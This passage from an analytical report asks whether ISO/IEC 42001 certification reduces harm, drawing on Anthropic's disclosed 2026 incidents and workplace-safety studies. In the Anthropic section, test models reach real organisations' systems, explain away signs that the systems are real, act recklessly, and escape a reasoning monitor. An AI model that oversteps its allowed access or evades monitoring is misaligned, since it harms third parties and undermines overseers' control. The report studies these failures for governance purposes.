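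A developer could also write its frontier framework into its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, so that auditors would have to check whether it had followed the framework. This seems an obvious use for a management system, since a framework does little good if the people training a model forget to run the tests it requires.

### A 2026 case: models that left their tests

Anthropic, which holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems so that it can design suitable safeguards. In these exercises, a model attacks an invented target in an environment that should be closed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases in which models gained access to the systems of real organisations. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration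 in an environment run by an outside supplier, Irregular, left them connected.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The four cases involved seven test runs and four models. Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise or trying to hide what they had done.

#### Did the certificate cover these tests?

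Anthropic's public statements do not make clear what its ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers. The 2025 announcement gives no scope and refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. An Anthropic help article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work, lists the certification. The Cloud Security Alliance's industry register, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), has an entry for the certification from October 2025 but also gives no scope.

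Certification bodies must make sure that a scope includes all the significant processes relevant to the AI system, and testing a commercial model before release very likely counts as one. But one of the four models was for internal research, and a scope limited to commercial products might leave it out. The scope on the certificate that was valid at the time should settle whether the testing was covered.

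Even if the certificate clearly covered the tests, the case would not show that certification had failed, because outsiders do not know how many unsafe tests Anthropic's management system prevented or how many there would have been without it. Nor does the company's thorough response show that certification worked, because it might have responded the same way without a certificate. The case can show which requirements would apply if the tests were in scope, and how demanding they would be.

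#### The test environment

Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to plan and control its processes, and A.6.2.4 requires it to document how it verifies and validates its systems. The risk assessment should also have considered harm to outsiders during a test, if Anthropic had recognised that as a risk. The impact assessment applies less clearly, because it focuses on a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and a test before release is not clearly any of these.

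These requirements do not include a check on whether a closed environment really is closed. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. An auditor could have questioned this but could not have cited a clause requiring a second layer.

Anthropic has since adopted far more concrete rules. By default, security tests have no internet access, and someone must verify this before every evaluation. Testers must confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere. The instructions must specify what is off limits, phrased as an order ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a statement of fact, which may turn out to be false.

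#### The supplier

The standard's controls on partners and suppliers fit the case best. A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners and suppliers, and A.10.3 requires a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits its approach to responsible AI. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and neither company knew about it until July.

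An auditor would ask whose job it was to check the connection. If nobody had that job, there could well be a nonconformity under A.10.2. If the contract gave the job to Irregular and Irregular made a mistake, Anthropic might have conformed to A.10.2 and still had the same incidents. The published accounts do not describe what the two companies had agreed.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced security safeguards to commit to the new rules. A future auditor could check whether each organisation has made that commitment.

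#### Monitoring

Clause 9.1 requires monitoring but lets the organisation decide what to monitor and when. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. It later wrote that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company found the first three incidents on 24 July, about three months after the earliest one in April. The case from January came to light only in August.

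A sampled review after the event could still conform to clause 9.1 if the organisation had planned to review that way and could justify the plan. The event-log control requires logging at least while a system is in use, which may not cover tests before release. Anthropic had kept logs of its tests. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July, missed some relevant records, and later widened the search to roughly 481 million. The wider search found no further cases as serious as the four.

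Monitors differ in what they catch, so more monitoring does not guarantee better monitoring. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Both types would count as monitoring in an audit, so the auditor would need to ask what each monitor had caught in tests.

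#### Telling the people affected

Anthropic identified the first three incidents on a Friday and notified the affected organisations the following Monday, but it still had one left to reach when it disclosed the incidents publicly that Thursday. By September it had notified all affected parties.

ISO/IEC 42001 would have required much less. The control on communicating incidents (A.8.4) concerns users of the AI system, and the affected organisations, like our firm's rejected applicants, were not users. Clause 7.4 requires an organisation to decide what to communicate, when and to whom, but it sets no deadline and does not mention victims. The reporting channel under A.8.3 would not have helped either, because the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed anything.

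#### Corrective action

What Anthropic did afterwards fits clause 10.2, on correcting nonconformities, quite closely. It stopped its security tests on the day its review found possible cases, searched for more, changed its procedures and tested newer models for the same behaviour. It also agreed to an independent investigation, which the clause does not require, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

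Clause 10.2 applies to nonconformities, and an incident that harms someone is not automatically one. An organisation that had no rule about checking the network, and had broken no other requirement, could argue that it had nothing to correct under this clause. A developer can prevent this by writing a rule that treats any unauthorised access to an outside system as a nonconformity.

The clause also does not specify how deep the search for causes must go. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. If the company had stopped at its first explanation, it could have fixed the network, recorded the cause and closed the investigation, and the models would have kept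 the same tendencies.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits, but Anthropic has since added one. In a simulated version of the exercise, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that the simulation may be a poor guide to real-world behaviour. Clause 10.2 requires the company to review whether its corrective action was effective, but the standard sets no threshold for judging whether 30% is low enough.

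## Has certification reduced harm in other fields?

Certification to older management-system standards has probably reduced harm in some places, though less reliably than the companies that sell certificates suggest. The best American study of workplace safety found about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses after certification. A Danish study that covered more certified workplaces found fewer severe accidents in them than in others, but the gap already existed two years before certification.

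ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for a study of whether certification reduces harm, because hardly any certified firm has completed a three-year certification cycle. The best available comparison is with older management-system standards, which also have firms plan, check and correct their work, use outside auditors, and don't require any particular level of performance. The most useful of these is OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that certification bodies helped to write in 1999 and that ISO 45001 has since replaced. A factory with a high injury rate could hold an OHSAS 18001 certificate, just as our firm, with its pass mark of 0.65, could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

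### Safer firms, or firms that became safer?

If certified factories have fewer injuries than uncertified ones, certification may have made them safer, or careful managers may both run safer factories and be more likely to seek certification. The second explanation is a selection effect, meaning a difference between certified and uncertified organisations that existed before certification.

The certified supplier is safer under either explanation, so a buyer choosing between two suppliers may not care which is right. But the answer should matter a lot to a government considering compulsory certification, because certification would not necessarily make careless managers take more care.

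Selection can also work in the opposite direction. If factories seek certification after a bad run of accidents, certified factories will look more dangerous than others. Their injuries will then probably fall even if certification has no effect, because bad runs tend to end.

The cleanest solution would be to assign certification at random, as researchers in Gujarat did with auditors. None of the studies below did this, but the stronger ones combine two other methods.

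The first is matching, in which researchers pair each certified workplace with an uncertified one that has a similar size, industry and injury record. Close matches are rare when there are many characteristics to compare, so researchers often use those characteristics to estimate how likely each workplace was to seek certification, then pair workplaces with similar probabilities. This is called propensity score matching.

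The second method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Injuries per 100 workers before | Injuries per 100 workers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified factories | 4.0 | 3.0 | −25% |
| Uncertified factories | 5.0 | 4.5 | −10% |

Someone who looked only at the "after" column would conclude that certification cuts injuries by a third. Someone who looked only at the certified factories would say 25%. But injuries also fell by 10% at factories that had no certificate, perhaps because of a new law or better machines. If the certified factories had followed the same trend, they would have reached 3.6. They reached 3.0, so the estimated effect of certification is

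1 − 3.0 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 17%

Difference-in-differences works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without certification, the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before certification, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. If a factory hires a new safety director who replaces the old saws and also applies for a certificate, the method will attribute any drop in injuries from the new saws to certification.

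### The American study

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used both methods on American workplaces from 1995 to 2016 in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*. Ten certification bodies gave the researchers the name, address and certification date of every American site they had certified to OHSAS 18001, according to an interview with the chair of ISO's committee on workplace safety (LRQA, *ISO 45001*, 2022). That came to just over 1,300 certifications.

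The researchers linked these sites to an injury survey that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics sends to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year. Private employers that receive it must answer. The data cover individual sites, which matters because a company may certify only some of its factories. Many earlier studies had relied on weaker evidence, such as asking managers whether their own safety system worked.

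Sites that became certified to OHSAS 18001 were already safer on average, which is a clear selection effect. In the version of the study that LRQA describes, which had not yet been peer reviewed, each additional injury or illness at a site was associated with 21% lower odds of adopting the standard in the next two years. Each additional case serious enough that someone lost working time was associated with 36% lower odds.

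Organizations improved further after certification. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that it reduced total injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. An earlier version of the paper estimated a 19% fall in cases with time off work. The estimate for the most severe cases was too imprecise to conclude much from.

This is the best evidence that a management-system standard can reduce harm, but it comes from fewer sites than the 1,300 certifications suggest. The analysis focused on roughly 300 certified establishments, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. The survey goes to a random sample of workplaces, so presumably many certified sites did not receive it at the right times. BSI sells certification, and the title of its publication goes far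 beyond what a study of injuries at roughly 300 American sites can support.

The other weakness is that employers record the injuries. David Michaels, in testimony to the US Congress, cited an official estimate that the survey captures only 40% to 70% of cases. Suppose a site has 100 injuries a year and records 70 of them before certification. If it still has 100 injuries afterwards but records only 56, recorded injuries will fall by 20%. There is no particular sign that this happened. Certification could also have raised the share of injuries recorded, since a certified site has to keep better records, and the true fall would then be larger than 20%.

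The study also doesn't explain how certification reduced injuries. LRQA's interviewee says more research is needed on what certified sites changed. Until that is known, it is hard to predict whether another standard would have the same result, let alone one for software.

### Denmark, where the gap came first

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared severe accidents at 805 certified Danish workplaces with those at 12,297 similar uncertified ones between 2010 and 2018, using data from a national insurance register.

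Certified workplaces had 14% fewer severe accidents than the others two years before certification and 15% fewer three years after it, so the gap barely changed. The later figure alone would have seemed to support the American result. For all reportable accidents taken together, the researchers found no decrease.

Safer workplaces may be more likely to seek certification, or workplaces may improve while they prepare for the audit, in which case the standard deserves some credit. Two years is quite a long time to prepare, so the first explanation seems more likely to me. Accident rates from four or five years before certification would be a better test.

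The Danish and American studies conflict less than they first appear to. The two Danish ratios, 0.86 before and 0.85 after, each have a margin of error of about 13%. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation puts the change between an 18% fall and an 18% rise. The study could easily have missed a real improvement of 10%, although a 20% fall would be just outside the range. The American study also counted every recorded injury and illness, while the main Danish result concerns severe accidents, which may be harder to prevent with better procedures.

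Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, misread the Danish result. They list it as a 15% reduction and call it comparable to their own findings, but it is a 15% difference, almost all of which existed before certification.

### Two programmes in Ontario

In *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system*, Macpherson and McLeod (2026) evaluated Ontario's certification programme, the Certificate of Recognition. They compared 346 certified firms with 310 similar uncertified firms between 2009 and 2020, using matching and difference-in-differences. Injuries that led to time off work fell by 28% more at certified firms than at uncertified ones, and "high-impact" injuries fell by 20% more. Injuries that did not lead to time off did not change relative to the uncertified firms.

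This has at least two possible explanations. Certification may prevent the more serious injuries in particular. Or certified firms may have learned to bring injured workers back the next day on light duties, so their injuries don't count as lost time. Sivaraj and colleagues raise this possibility for Alberta's version of the programme. Reclassification alone would have increased the number of injuries without lost time, but that number stayed flat. However, if certification prevented some injuries and firms reclassified others, the two effects could have cancelled out.

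Macpherson and McLeod also found no effect outside construction or in small firms, and they warn that even the benefit in construction may reflect selection they could not measure.

Sivaraj and colleagues studied a newer Ontario programme, similar to certification, in which firms work through a list of safety topics and get a rebate on their insurance premiums. They matched 1,680 participating firms with non-participants and followed them for up to four years. Overall, the rate of lost-time injuries did not change significantly. But the study ran through the pandemic, and when COVID-19 claims were excluded, the rate fell by 9% among firms that joined in the first wave and 11% among those that joined in the second, relative to other firms.

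Here, injuries fell by 19% in manufacturing, but there was no significant effect in construction. *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001*, a Spanish study by Lafuente and Abad, compared routine operations with project work. According to Sivaraj and colleagues, it also found fewer injuries in manufacturing but not in construction. This makes some sense because a factory repeats the same tasks in the same place, so a written procedure stays useful, whereas a building site changes every week.

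But Macpherson and McLeod found the opposite pattern. The programmes may suit different industries. Some of these patterns may also be chance, since researchers who divide their firms by industry, size, year and experience will usually find a group where the programme seems to work. I would put more weight on the overall results than on any one industry.

### Six companies in Iran

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) found no overall benefit from certification. It compared three certified Iranian manufacturers with three uncertified ones from 1999 to 2009, covering 66 company-years and 998 injuries.

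One of the three certified companies had a large drop in injuries, from about 16 per 100 employees a year to about 5. This is doubtful evidence that certification helped, because the company's rate had already fallen from 20 in 1999 to 16 in 2001, before it was certified in 2002. One of the uncertified companies also improved, from 7.6 injuries per 100 employees in 2007 to 1.0 in 2009.

With only six companies, the study was very unlikely to detect a moderate effect. After adjustment for differences between companies and over time, its results are compatible with anywhere from about 0.15 to 4.7 times as many injuries before certification as after. That range includes both a 20% reduction and a large increase following certification. One of the certified companies had only two full years of data after certification.

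Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that departments did not report every injury to the safety office, perhaps deliberately and especially after certification. They reasonably conclude that implementing OHSAS 18001 does not guarantee better safety, but the study is not evidence that the standard has no effect.

### South Africa's star ratings

Critics of safety certification sometimes cite South Africa, where early studies of mines found no relationship between star ratings and accidents. Hedlund (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion about manufacturers. He studied the relationship between serious injuries and a voluntary scheme run by NOSA, a South African safety organisation whose auditors award companies up to five stars, with a further award for an elite group.

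Hedlund sent a questionnaire to 399 manufacturers that had received a rating between 1997 and 1999, and got 234 usable replies. To limit the effect of under-reporting, he counted only deaths and permanent disabilities. The table compares the numbers companies reported with the numbers expected at the national rate for manufacturing.

| Rating | Deaths reported | Deaths expected | Disabilities reported | Disabilities expected |
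|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three stars | 5 | 5.4 | 26 | 47 |
| Four stars | 15 | 12.8 | 28 | 136 |
| Five stars | 9 | 13.5 | 45 | 176 |
| Elite award | 0 | 5.9 | 8 | 60 |
| Total | 29 | 37.6 | 107 | 419 |

The difference in disabilities is very large, but the difference in deaths is small enough to be due to chance. Hedlund suggests that the national statistics may be inaccurate, or that fatal accidents have different causes. A simpler possibility is that companies answering a questionnaire about the past three years are more likely to forget a disability than a death.

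The scheme's rules also create part of the relationship between ratings and injuries. A company needs a low rate of lost-time injuries to get five stars, and one with a recent death cannot compete for the elite award, which partly explains why the elite row shows zero deaths. Without that row, there were 29 deaths, compared with about 32 expected, but leaving it out biases the comparison against the scheme because it removes the companies with the best records.

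The study has no control group, and companies with high ratings were more likely to reply, so it is weaker evidence than the American, Danish and Ontario studies. It does cover far more companies than the Iranian study.

NOSA's scheme requires management procedures, as ISO's standards do, but it also sets specific rules, such as a limit on how high workers may stack goods. Such rules could make the scheme more effective because an auditor can check them by measurement. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable rules for AI systems and leaves such limits to the company. Even if Hedlund is right about NOSA, his results are therefore fairly weak evidence about the effects of ISO/IEC 42001.

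### Quality, pollution and data breaches

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined whether adopting ISO 9001, the quality standard, affected workers' injuries, which are not the standard's main subject. It used insurance records from California to compare 471 companies that adopted the standard with 471 matched companies that did not. According to the abstract, injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not.

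I would be careful with even the slight fall. In the years before adoption, injury costs rose by about 25% at the adopters where the researchers could measure the change, and fell by about 4% at the matched companies. Because the trends were not parallel, some of the later improvement may have been a return to normal after unusually bad years. The adopters did much better in other respects, with faster growth in sales and jobs and a far lower chance of going out of business.

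This is roughly what we would expect, since a management system helps a company pursue its chosen objectives. If our firm's only objective under ISO/IEC 42001 were to save recruiters time, it might well save them a lot of time and do little for applicants.

Pollution is closer to AI in one respect, because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied ISO 14001, the environmental standard, at over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, despite the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions (the "weak sword" of the title), which is encouraging for other voluntary standards. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a related study of about 3,700 facilities by the same researchers, found that joining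 ISO 14001 also improved compliance with government regulations.

These facilities were already bound by a law that a regulator enforced. Certification may have helped them comply, which would be a real benefit, but that doesn't show it would have achieved the same without the law.

Other studies have found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*. Their own study of American transport equipment makers, published as *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance* (2019), suggests that certification may reduce the pollution that large firms release on their own sites, but that small firms and off-site pollution may need other incentives or regulation.

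ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security, would be the most interesting comparison for an AI developer, but sound studies of whether it prevents data breaches seem to be lacking. Such studies would be difficult because a company may not notice a breach for months. If certification improves monitoring, certified companies could appear to have more breaches just because they detect more of them. Companies with valuable data are also likely both to attract attackers and to want certificates. The same problems would affect a study of ISO/IEC 42001.

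### What if the certificate is only for show?

Symbolic adoption means holding a certificate while daily practice departs from the documented system. Our firm would be doing this if its procedure required a fairness test before every release, its engineers skipped the test whenever they were busy, and someone tidied up the records in the month before the audit.

A company has a financial reason to write procedures and not follow them. Many customers ask only for the certificate before they sign a contract, and writing a procedure is cheaper than following it. Following it mostly benefits people outside the company.

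*The consequences of ISO 45001* (Joo and Baek, 2023) used a government survey to compare 652 certified manufacturing workplaces in South Korea with 652 matched uncertified ones. The certified workplaces scored higher on leadership, workers' participation and the place of safety in everyday management, but the two groups did not differ significantly in numbers of injuries and deaths. Joo and Baek offer symbolic adoption as an explanation.

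This explanation is possible, but the data don't establish it. Workplaces that had adopted the standard only for show would not be expected to have much better leadership or participation, unless the safety representatives who answered the questions rated them too generously. The certified workplaces also reported 27% fewer injuries on average (0.24 a year compared with 0.33). That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the standard has no effect. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether either group improved.

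Most of Hedlund's respondents disagreed that they could hide a sensitive safety issue from a NOSA auditor, but a sizeable minority did not disagree. Companies in that minority tended to have worse attitudes to safety, yet their star ratings were not significantly lower. About a third of all respondents agreed that safety works until they are busy and then other things take priority. Hedlund also describes a case from his earlier research in which a safety officer concealed the deaths of two contractors by letting the company's rating lapse. Auditors looked only at the past 365 days, so the company could wait until the deaths were too old to count.

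In 2012, a fire at a textile factory in Karachi killed at least 262 workers. The emergency exits were locked and the windows had bars. Three weeks before the fire, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

One terrible case can't show how common the problem is, and Hedlund's questionnaire covered only one scheme in one country.

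Symbolic adoption also means that an average can hide differences between certified sites. The American estimate of 20% would be the same if every site had cut its injuries by 20%, or if half had cut them by 40% and the other half had changed only their paperwork, assuming both halves started with the same number of injuries. A buyer can't tell from a certificate which half a supplier belongs to. The buyer would learn more from the supplier's injury record or, in our firm's case, the results of the last ten fairness tests.

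### What carries over to AI?

Researchers could study workplace certification because the law, rather than ISO, defines a work injury, and employers have to record each one. Researchers can then divide the total by hours worked or the number of employees. Engineers also already know how to prevent many injuries, so a management system has useful measures to organise.

AI only partly meets the first condition. A robot crushing a worker's hand is a work injury like any other. Beyond such cases, definitions of harm vary, for example between the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, so a researcher comparing certified and uncertified AI firms across countries would first have to decide what to count.

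Recording AI harms is a bigger problem. Employers miss many injuries, but they usually notice when someone goes to hospital. Our firm's applicants don't know that the program passed them over, and the firm doesn't know who would have got the job. EU providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents from December 2027, but most AI harms have no equivalent of the American injury survey, in which every employer surveyed must by law answer the same questions. Without such a survey, a certified firm that looked hard for harm would seem worse than an uncertified firm that didn't look.

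AI firms could measure the denominator better than factories do, because software can log every use. Our firm, for example, knows that the program reads about 500,000 applications from women a year. But exposure is hard to compare across AI products. An hour of work is much the same in two furniture factories, while a screened CV, a chatbot conversation and an overnight agent run are not comparable units. A study would therefore have to cover only one kind of product, and firms would have to share figures they may prefer to keep private.

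I would most expect certification to help with AI harms that have known remedies, because a management system can make sure that someone installs the control and checks that it still works. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, found that engineering controls reduce injuries more than other approaches do. A guard on a saw, for example, works even when the operator is tired. Some AI controls are similar, such as a database that blocks an agent's command to delete a file, or a test environment with no connection to the internet.

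For other AI harms, nobody has a reliable safeguard. Two of Anthropic's newer models, for example, still took a severely harmful action in about 30% of simulated runs. An auditor can confirm that a developer measured this rate, assigned someone to work on it and scheduled a review, but a developer can do all of this without knowing how to reduce the rate to zero.

An employer can also save money by preventing injuries, because it loses the labour of workers who get hurt and may face higher insurance premiums. Our firm, by contrast, loses nothing when its program passes over a good applicant, unless the client notices. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the American figure of 20% to the 25,000 applications from women that still fail to reach a recruiter each year and assume the certificate would prevent 5,000 of those failures.

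A fairer test would start with firms that sell CV-screening programs, since they have a definable harm, a natural denominator and at least one workable remedy. Our firm raised its ratio from 0.70 to 0.83 before it was certified, largely by retraining the program. A study that began on the day of certification would therefore miss the improvement, while one that later compared the firm with its uncertified competitors would attribute all of the improvement to certification.

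## Does certification reduce AI incidents?

Nobody seems to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces AI incidents. Searches of research preprints and the wider web in December 2026 found no study that compares incident rates at certified and uncertified organisations, or at the same organisations before and after certification. They also found no data that follow a group of firms over several years, and no estimates of how many past incidents the standard could have prevented. A certification body may have an unpublished study, but a buyer can't rely on it.

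Existing studies of organisations that adopted the standard measure benefits other than fewer incidents. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, summarises two of these studies, one from logistics and one from clinical settings, which report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. A certificate may well increase customers' trust in a company even if its AI has become no safer.

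ISMS.online tells prospective buyers that organisations with formal AI risk frameworks "experience fewer costly incidents", but it cites no study alongside the claim. The claim could be true, though hardly anyone has the data needed to check it.

### What does an incident rate need?

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by some measure of use, such as the number of conversations held or applications processed. To compare rates with and without certification, a researcher also needs to know when each organisation got its certificate and which products it covers.

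The measure of use can reverse the conclusion. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes up three things: how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often a use leads to harm. They worked through the example of Americans who turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm:

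| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that went wrong | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad conversations rose by two-thirds even though the share of conversations that went badly fell by nearly half, so judging whether fewer people suffer harm requires both figures. The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT also hold for other chatbots. Their model gave a 59% chance that use had grown while the rate fell, and a 32% chance that the evidence was too weak to classify the trend.

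The same example shows why a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. By their estimate, OpenAI's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, and in about 8% from October to December, after OpenAI had changed the model twice. A company that ran a service on that model and was certified in August 2025 would have seen a large improvement without changing anything itself.

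Dates and scopes also complicate matching incidents to certificates. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI harms, added an entry about Kiro, an Amazon coding tool. According to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), Kiro reportedly contributed to a 13-hour outage of an AWS cost-reporting service in mainland China. AWS has held a certificate since November 2024, but the four services it originally covered included neither Kiro nor the cost-reporting service. In another new entry, Anthropic is the victim of three Chinese companies that, according to Anthropic, used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Matching incidents to certificates by company name would count both entries against certified companies.

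Even identifying the certified companies is hard. In a critique of the certification system, Tesseract Academy notes that IAF CertSearch does not let users list certificates by certification body. A researcher could look up companies one at a time and confirm some certificates, but a company missing from the results might be uncertified or might have restricted access to its entry.

### What do the incident databases record?

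People send news articles, court filings and similar documents to the AIID, and human editors decide what to include. The database counts alleged harms and near harms, and it held about 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of all submissions, so the contents depend quite heavily on what a small group of people read.

Incident counts also depend on where the editors look. Atherton reports that the database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, many of them from earlier years, because he had been searching news from the Balkans and southeastern Europe. One was a 2023 fake video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. This work is valuable, but a chart of incidents by the date they were added would show a rise in 2026 that reflects his searches.

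The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each event as an incident, a hazard or neither, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The system adds new articles to an event for only four days, so news of a trial verdict a year later can enter the monitor as a second incident.

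The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. One entry was Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity, which the monitor filed as a hazard with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm. Because the total includes statements like this, it is not a count of AI failures. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share depends on how much journalists write about AI and doesn't account for how much people use it.

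The third well-known source, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to classify AIID reports by cause, type of harm and severity. Because it doesn't collect incidents of its own, it can't independently confirm a trend found in the AIID. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents.

Measuring severity would be useful in a study of certification, since a firm that goes from one fatal incident to three billing errors has improved even though its incident count has risen. But people disagree about how severe incidents are. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated the harm in the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the experts' agreed ratings at least as closely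 as the experts had matched each other, though the experts had not matched each other closely.

Mengesha and colleagues also tried to answer their chatbot question for 2025 from the two databases. The OECD's monitor returned 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots, three cases with four victims remained. The AIID returned 12 matches, and their automated count of the harm in them was between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that came from two entries, one on an OpenAI statement about its users as a whole and one on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. Their own estimate from usage data was 4 million. Studies of certification would measure different things depending on which of these counts they used.

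### Which incidents go missing?

Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases built on news reports to catch sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers, but to miss slow, scattered harms that nobody traces to an AI system. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) illustrates this gap. Of 133 AIID incidents from May to November 2025, it classed 81 as misuse, 36 as unreliable outputs and 7 as supply-chain problems. Only nine fell into all other categories, including bias and gradual decline in performance. The paper suggests that companies often don't disclose such failures.

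Our firm's failure is of this kind. If its program passes over thousands of women with career breaks, reporters probably won't write about it, and no incident database will list it, whether or not the firm is certified.

Fame probably makes certified companies look worse in incident counts. Google, Microsoft, AWS and Anthropic all hold certificates, and journalists write about their mistakes. A small uncertified vendor could make the same mistake unnoticed.

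Companies know the most about their own AI incidents, but they have good reasons not to disclose them. McGregor (2026), who founded the AIID, explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to record its nonconformities and what it did about them, so certification should produce more such records, but it gives the firm no new reason to publish them.

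Even when an incident reaches a database, the entry leaves out most of what a study would need. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields in the AIID with those in AIAAIC, another public collection. Neither had a field for the AI system's version, the incident's severity or its cause. Neither list of fields includes certification status, so a researcher would have to add it by hand for every entry.

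### One failure, counted several ways

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reviews how regulators, researchers and databases define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents. It finds inconsistencies at every stage, and several would change the result of a study on certification.

Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses count. The AIID includes them, the OECD counts them separately as hazards, and the EU's AI Act mostly limits "serious incidents" to events that have already done harm. If certification worked as intended and a firm began catching its mistakes just before they hurt anyone, its OECD incident count would fall, but its AIID count might not change.

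There is also no agreement on where one incident ends and the next begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If our firm's faulty release wrongly screened out 3,000 women at 40 clients, that could count as one incident, 40 or 3,000. Each count is defensible, but researchers have to choose one in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever made certification look best.

Incident dates are just as poorly defined. The European Commission's draft reporting form has fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected, but it doesn't define these terms. The end could be the day the firm fixed the program or the day the harm stopped. If the firm was certified between those two days, the choice might determine whether the incident counts as occurring before or after certification.

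Classification schemes vary too, and the AIID hosts several but hasn't applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues worry less about this than about differing definitions of an incident, since one scheme can describe causes and another can describe harms. That seems right, because a researcher can reclassify old reports but can't recover incidents that a narrow definition excluded.

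The inconsistency in monitoring may matter most for this question. Companies look for incidents in different ways, and no common standard specifies how they should. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A firm with good monitoring software but no way for outsiders to complain could miss a large share of its own failures. Control A.8.3 in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a way for outsiders to report harm, so firms that apply it will probably find more of these failures.

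### The study of 480 incidents

The closest to direct evidence is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026), a study of how organisations had managed their AI before and after it failed. The study narrowed 1,365 entries in the AI Incident Database to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. It excluded scams, impersonation, misinformation and other malicious misuse, which makes sense because the people responsible for these wouldn't be running an AI management system.

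They then used automated text analysis to look for signs that the organisations had followed nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, NIST's framework and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Words like "recall" and "shutdown", for instance, counted as evidence that an organisation had withdrawn a system. The main results were:

- In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires.
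- Among incidents that called for a formal report under Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of one.
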